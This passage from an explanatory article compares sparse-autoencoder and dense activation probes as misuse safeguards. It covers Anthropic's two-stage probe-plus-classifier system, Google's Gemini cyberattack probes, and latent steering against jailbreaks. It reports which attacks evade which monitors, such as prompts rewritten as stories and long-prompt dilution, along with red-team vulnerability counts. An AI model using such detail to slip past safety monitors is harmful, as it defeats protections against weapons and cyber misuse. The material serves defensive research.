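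Adding a remark or wrapper to an otherwise unchanged sentence replaced nearly half of the active latents. Changing the punctuation replaced about a fifth, and changing a word replaced about an eighth. The argument for sparse features relied on a concept's latent continuing to fire when the framing changes. Many latents evidently stop firing, although those that matter for detecting harm could be steadier than average.

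To find out, Mei and Ma trained SAE probes to detect harmful prompts, using 1,800 prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix, half of them harmful. They trained only on unaltered prompts and then tested on altered versions of new ones:

| Model | Latents used | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 415 | 0.941 | 0.926 to 0.938 | 4.2% to 8.0% |
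| Llama 3.1 8B | 862 | 0.919 | 0.906 to 0.923 | 5.5% to 9.5% |

The probes ranked prompts almost as well as before, even though many of their inputs had changed, but between one in 24 and one in 10 decisions flipped because of changes unrelated to the request. The amount of change in the latents poorly predicted how much performance dropped. On Llama, scattering punctuation through the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.907. Adding a distracting task lowered it to almost the same value, but changed the latents far more.

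Mei and Ma traced most of the errors to small sets of latents. For each case, they kept up to 20 latents that changed strongly and in the same direction across several versions of a prompt. Resetting only these latents to their values on the original prompt reversed 72 percent of the errors on altered prompts. This helps diagnose an SAE probe, but a detector in use doesn't have the original prompt.

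The altered prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so this was a much milder shift than leaving out a whole dataset. The study compares original with altered prompts but does not compare SAE probes with dense probes on raw activations, so it is unclear whether a dense probe's predictions would have changed less often.

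## What the results mean for safeguards against misuse

By early 2026, AI companies were using activation probes in their safeguards, and the probes they described were dense. Google had deployed some in public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic had tested one on a month of real Claude traffic. The companies' papers mention SAEs only as related work and don't compare their probes with probes on SAE latents, so their choice of dense probes isn't further evidence against SAEs. The results do show what an SAE probe would have to compete with.

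### Replacing a second language model with a probe

The established way to catch misuse that a model fails to refuse is to have another language model check the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which has one classifier for prompts and one for the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Screening traffic to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

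The researchers looked for cheaper ways to detect bioweapons requests, using about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts consisted of about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in training, and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other Claude models.

The simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than even the smallest language-model classifier, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. A better probe gives each token a score s and keeps a running average m:

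m(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 m(t−1)

The prompt's score is the highest value of m. If one token scores 1 and all the others score 0, the prompt scores 0.5, while three such tokens in a row give 0.875. A run of high-scoring tokens therefore raises the score more than a single one does, and the length of the prompt no longer dilutes the score.

This probe performed better than a classifier that uses 2 percent as much compute as the guarded model, and worse than one that uses 9 percent. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give an illustrative figure of about 0.1 percent for the probe, because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. They compared detectors by the share of harmful prompts caught at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent.

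Using the probe as a filter in front of the strongest classifier cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The attackers in the test data were not trying to evade these particular detectors. Any safeguard needs separate testing against adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to a detector.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a production system. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and monitors both the prompt and the model's answer. Its first stage is a linear probe on the activations of every layer.

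Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, which may be harmless until its last few sentences. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens. They then gave position t, with averaged score z(t), this weight in training:

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third gets more than 99 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening low scores without a penalty. In a conversation labelled harmless, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty.

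The main comparison used about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, whose work had not appeared in the training data. Every detector was set to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A harmful answer got past the probe in about 1.4 percent of the red-teamers' exchanges. That nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes on fewer layers did worse.

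Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two language-model classifiers, because the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the other language model's did.

The final system sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier only if the probe's score passes a threshold, then combines the two scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it as a shadow deployment, scoring live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for evaluation. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. It used 3.5 percent as much compute as the previous generation.

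In about 198,000 attack attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they tested, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five serious vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The savings in computation are much better established than any gain in robustness.

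### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. They used activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and some conversations with several turns. They then tested the probes on three types of input that did not occur in training: prompts of up to about a million tokens, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Four of the researchers, including Nanda, had also worked on DeepMind's negative results for SAEs.

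The probe they selected for further study is dense but not linear. A small neural network transforms each token's activations, and the probe computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table compares its errors with those of a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to classify the prompt:

| Test prompts | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
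|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless coding prompts | Flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
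| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

As in Anthropic's study, the linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from the attack. Its other error rates are probably higher than they need to be. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

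The selected probe caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. DeepMind's 2025 test contained only jailbreaks that leave the original request readable, so a dense probe's near-perfect score on that test does not show how well it would detect stories like these.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8 percent of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

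The dense-probe results also raise the standard for SAE probes. On the public tasks, taken from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, the best dense designs beat logistic regression by about 3 points of AUROC on average. A new SAE probe that beats only logistic regression may therefore still perform worse than the dense probes available to a developer.

### What a sparse probe would cost

Running an SAE sounds expensive next to a linear probe, but the cost depends on how many latents the detector needs. Take a model with 4,096 dimensions and an SAE with 131,072 latents, the sizes in Fomin's tests on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the multiplications per token for one layer, by simple arithmetic:

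| Detector | Calculation | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 4,096 | about 4,100 |
| Probe on 20 latents, computed separately | 20 × 4,096, plus 20 | about 82,000 |
| Full SAE encoding | 131,072 × 4,096 | about 537 million |

An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. Full encoding would add nearly 7 percent to that, and the 20-latent probe about a thousandth of a percent. The sparse probe needs about 20 times as many multiplications as a dense probe on one layer, but fewer than a dense probe on many layers, like Anthropic's. A dense probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers of this width needs about 188,000 multiplications.

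The saving is possible only if each latent can be computed without the others. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders allow this because a latent's value depends only on its own weighted sum of the activations and, for JumpReLU, its own threshold, so the detector can store 20 rows of the encoder matrix and discard the other 131,052. In a standard TopK SAE, a latent keeps its value only if it is among the k largest, so the detector has to compute every latent to determine whether one is active.

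The developer could avoid this by reading the 20 values before the TopK step. But a probe on those values would be just another linear probe on the raw activations, which the developer could run with 4,096 multiplications.

The compute needed to run sparse probes therefore doesn't rule them out by itself. Training the SAE takes more compute, and a developer who wanted latents from every layer, to match Anthropic's probe, would need to train a separate SAE for each. The compute for both training and running would be easier to justify if sparse probes generalized better.

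### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 59.5 percent of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7 percent of harmless prompts at a strict threshold. Suppose that a service receives one million prompts and that one in a thousand is a jailbreak. The share of jailbreaks is an assumption, and the rest is arithmetic:

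- Of 1,000 jailbreaks, the probe flags 595.
- Of 999,000 harmless prompts, it flags about 36,960.
- Of about 37,560 flags in total, 595 are correct, or about 1.6 percent.

If the service refused every flagged prompt, it would turn away about 62 harmless users for each jailbreak it stopped, and 405 jailbreaks would still get through. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.06 percent for half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate.

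If a second check that uses more computation reviews the prompts the probe flags, a false alarm from the probe means some extra computation for the company, and the user gets a refusal only if the second check also flags the prompt. In this invented example, the second check recognizes 90 percent of the jailbreaks it receives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless prompts. The "looser" threshold is Fomin's default of 0.5, at which his probe caught 71.2 percent of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8 percent of harmless prompts.

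| Probe threshold | Prompts sent to second check | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no second check | None | 595 | 36,960 | 1.6% |
| Strict | 37,560 | 536 | 370 | 59% |
| Looser | 68,640 | 641 | 680 | 49% |

With a second check, the looser threshold stops more jailbreaks than the strict probe alone and refuses less than a fiftieth as many harmless prompts. The more compute-intensive classifier still processes only 7 percent of the traffic. Anthropic's figures follow the same pattern. Out of a million queries, its probe would escalate about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500.

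A second check can't catch a jailbreak that the probe never escalates, so the probe's threshold should be loose. The second check also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. If both react to the same alarming words, the second might wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless prompts it receives instead of 1 percent. At the strict threshold, the service would then refuse about 7,390 harmless prompts, and only 7 percent of its refusals would be correct.

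### SAE probes as first or second detector

The evidence doesn't support making an SAE probe the main detector. DeepMind's sparse probes generalized worse than its dense one. Later tests on held-out datasets gave mixed results, with no consistent advantage for SAE latents on harmful requests or jailbreaks. A developer with no other information should start with a dense probe and read the activations in a way that suits long prompts.

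That advice might not hold for every task. Fomin cites a production system from Goodfire and Rakuten that uses SAE probes to find personal data. He also points out that a developer can run a small open model alongside its main one and read the small model's activations. The developer could then use an existing public SAE, but the detector would depend on how well the small model represents the prompt's meaning.

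An SAE probe could still be worth adding as a second detector if it caught prompts that the dense probe missed, even if it were slightly worse overall. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a language model illustrates this. Fomin's results are somewhat encouraging because his two probes did well on different datasets, but we can't tell from accuracy figures whether two detectors fail on the same prompts. On HarmBench, the dense probe caught 43 percent of requests and the SAE probe caught 36 percent. Together they might catch anywhere from 43 percent, if the SAE probe caught nothing new, to 79 percent, if they caught none of the same requests.

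There is also reason to expect less from this pairing than from Anthropic's, because a language-model classifier processes the text with a different network, while the SAE computes its latents from the same activations that the dense probe takes as input. If a jailbreak removes the signal from those activations, neither the probe nor the latents will contain it. Adding the latents could help only where the dense probe makes poor use of the available information.

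The evidence for SAE probes as additional detectors is therefore indirect. A useful experiment would start with a dense probe and a language-model classifier, add an SAE probe, and measure how many more unfamiliar jailbreaks the system catches at the same false positive rate. It would also need a control that adds a second dense probe instead, since combining almost any two imperfect detectors can help a little.

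### Auditing data and explaining alarms

SAEs have worked best for auditing training data, where their latents exposed the academic-formatting and question-mark flaws. This matters for the companies' systems because much of their training data is synthetic, like the prompts in which Bricken and colleagues found the formatting flaw. A developer can audit the data once, before training, so the finished safeguard doesn't have to run an SAE. Simpler methods may find the same flaws, so the case for using an SAE is strongest when a suitable one already exists.

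Latents could plausibly be used to explain alarms to human reviewers, but this use is much less well tested. Fomin's ranked lists of latents are the most developed version, and he leaves testing them with people to future work. He also cautions that a latent's contribution to the score shows what influenced the classifier, not whether the model would have complied with the request.

SAE latents can also help explain a dense probe's score. Apart from a constant, the score is the sum of a contribution from each active latent, (w·dᵢ) zᵢ, and a remainder that the SAE can't account for. A company could therefore keep the dense probe, which is the better detector, and still show reviewers which latents raised the score. Only flagged prompts would need full SAE encoding, and these make up less than 4 percent of traffic at the strict threshold in the example.

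The remainder could be a problem on the very prompts that reviewers find hardest. DeepMind's reconstructions lost the most useful information on unfamiliar prompts, so an explanation might omit the information that revealed a new jailbreak. Reviewers should at least see how large the remainder is. A proper test would give some reviewers the prompts with explanations and others the prompts alone, then compare their speed and accuracy, including on prompts where the explanation is misleading.

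### Changing the model's behaviour

SAEs have been more clearly successful at preventing jailbreaks from working. In February 2026, Assogba and colleagues used latents to steer four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, changing the activations while each model was running. On jailbreaks absent from training, their method made the models safer with less loss of usefulness than comparable steering in the raw activations.

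The method uses pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak wrapper. It compares the latents on the request's tokens, leaving out the wrapper's, and uses a statistical test to find the latents that shift consistently when the wrapper is present. At run time, it pushes these latents back towards their values on the plain request, which the model would usually refuse.

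The training pairs came from five wrappers. The unfamiliar attacks were another wrapper and six ways of rewriting the request, such as adding a false appeal to authority. The method also did better than dense steering against PAIR, in which an attacking language model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's answers.

The improvement came from both using latents and selecting them carefully. When the researchers left out both token matching and the statistical test, steering with latents made one of the models safe but nearly useless. Dense steering still worked poorly with token matching. Good results often took tens to hundreds of latents, which may be why earlier attempts with only a few had failed.

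As steering made the models safer, it also made them worse at following ordinary instructions. Latent adversarial training, a method that fine-tunes the model on more data, reached higher peak safety than steering on three of the four models, but it didn't let the user adjust the balance between safety and instruction-following afterwards.

This result doesn't contradict the poor performance of SAE probes, because the task is different. A detector has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it outputs a score that a company can act on. Steering applies the same change to every prompt and flags none of them. The latents used for steering reflect how a jailbreak changes the model's processing of a request. Every request in the training pairs was harmful, so the latents didn't have to distinguish harmful from harmless intent to be selected.

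Steering also needs no SAE once the latents and the strength of the change are fixed. The method adds α Δᵢ to each selected latent and keeps the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, so everything else cancels out:

new h = h + α Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ

The sum runs over the selected latents, where Δᵢ is the average shift of latent i and α is the strength. The sum is the same vector for every token, so a developer can compute it in advance. As in data auditing, the SAE is needed only before deployment. In a model of the size used above, the running system only adds 4,096 numbers per token.
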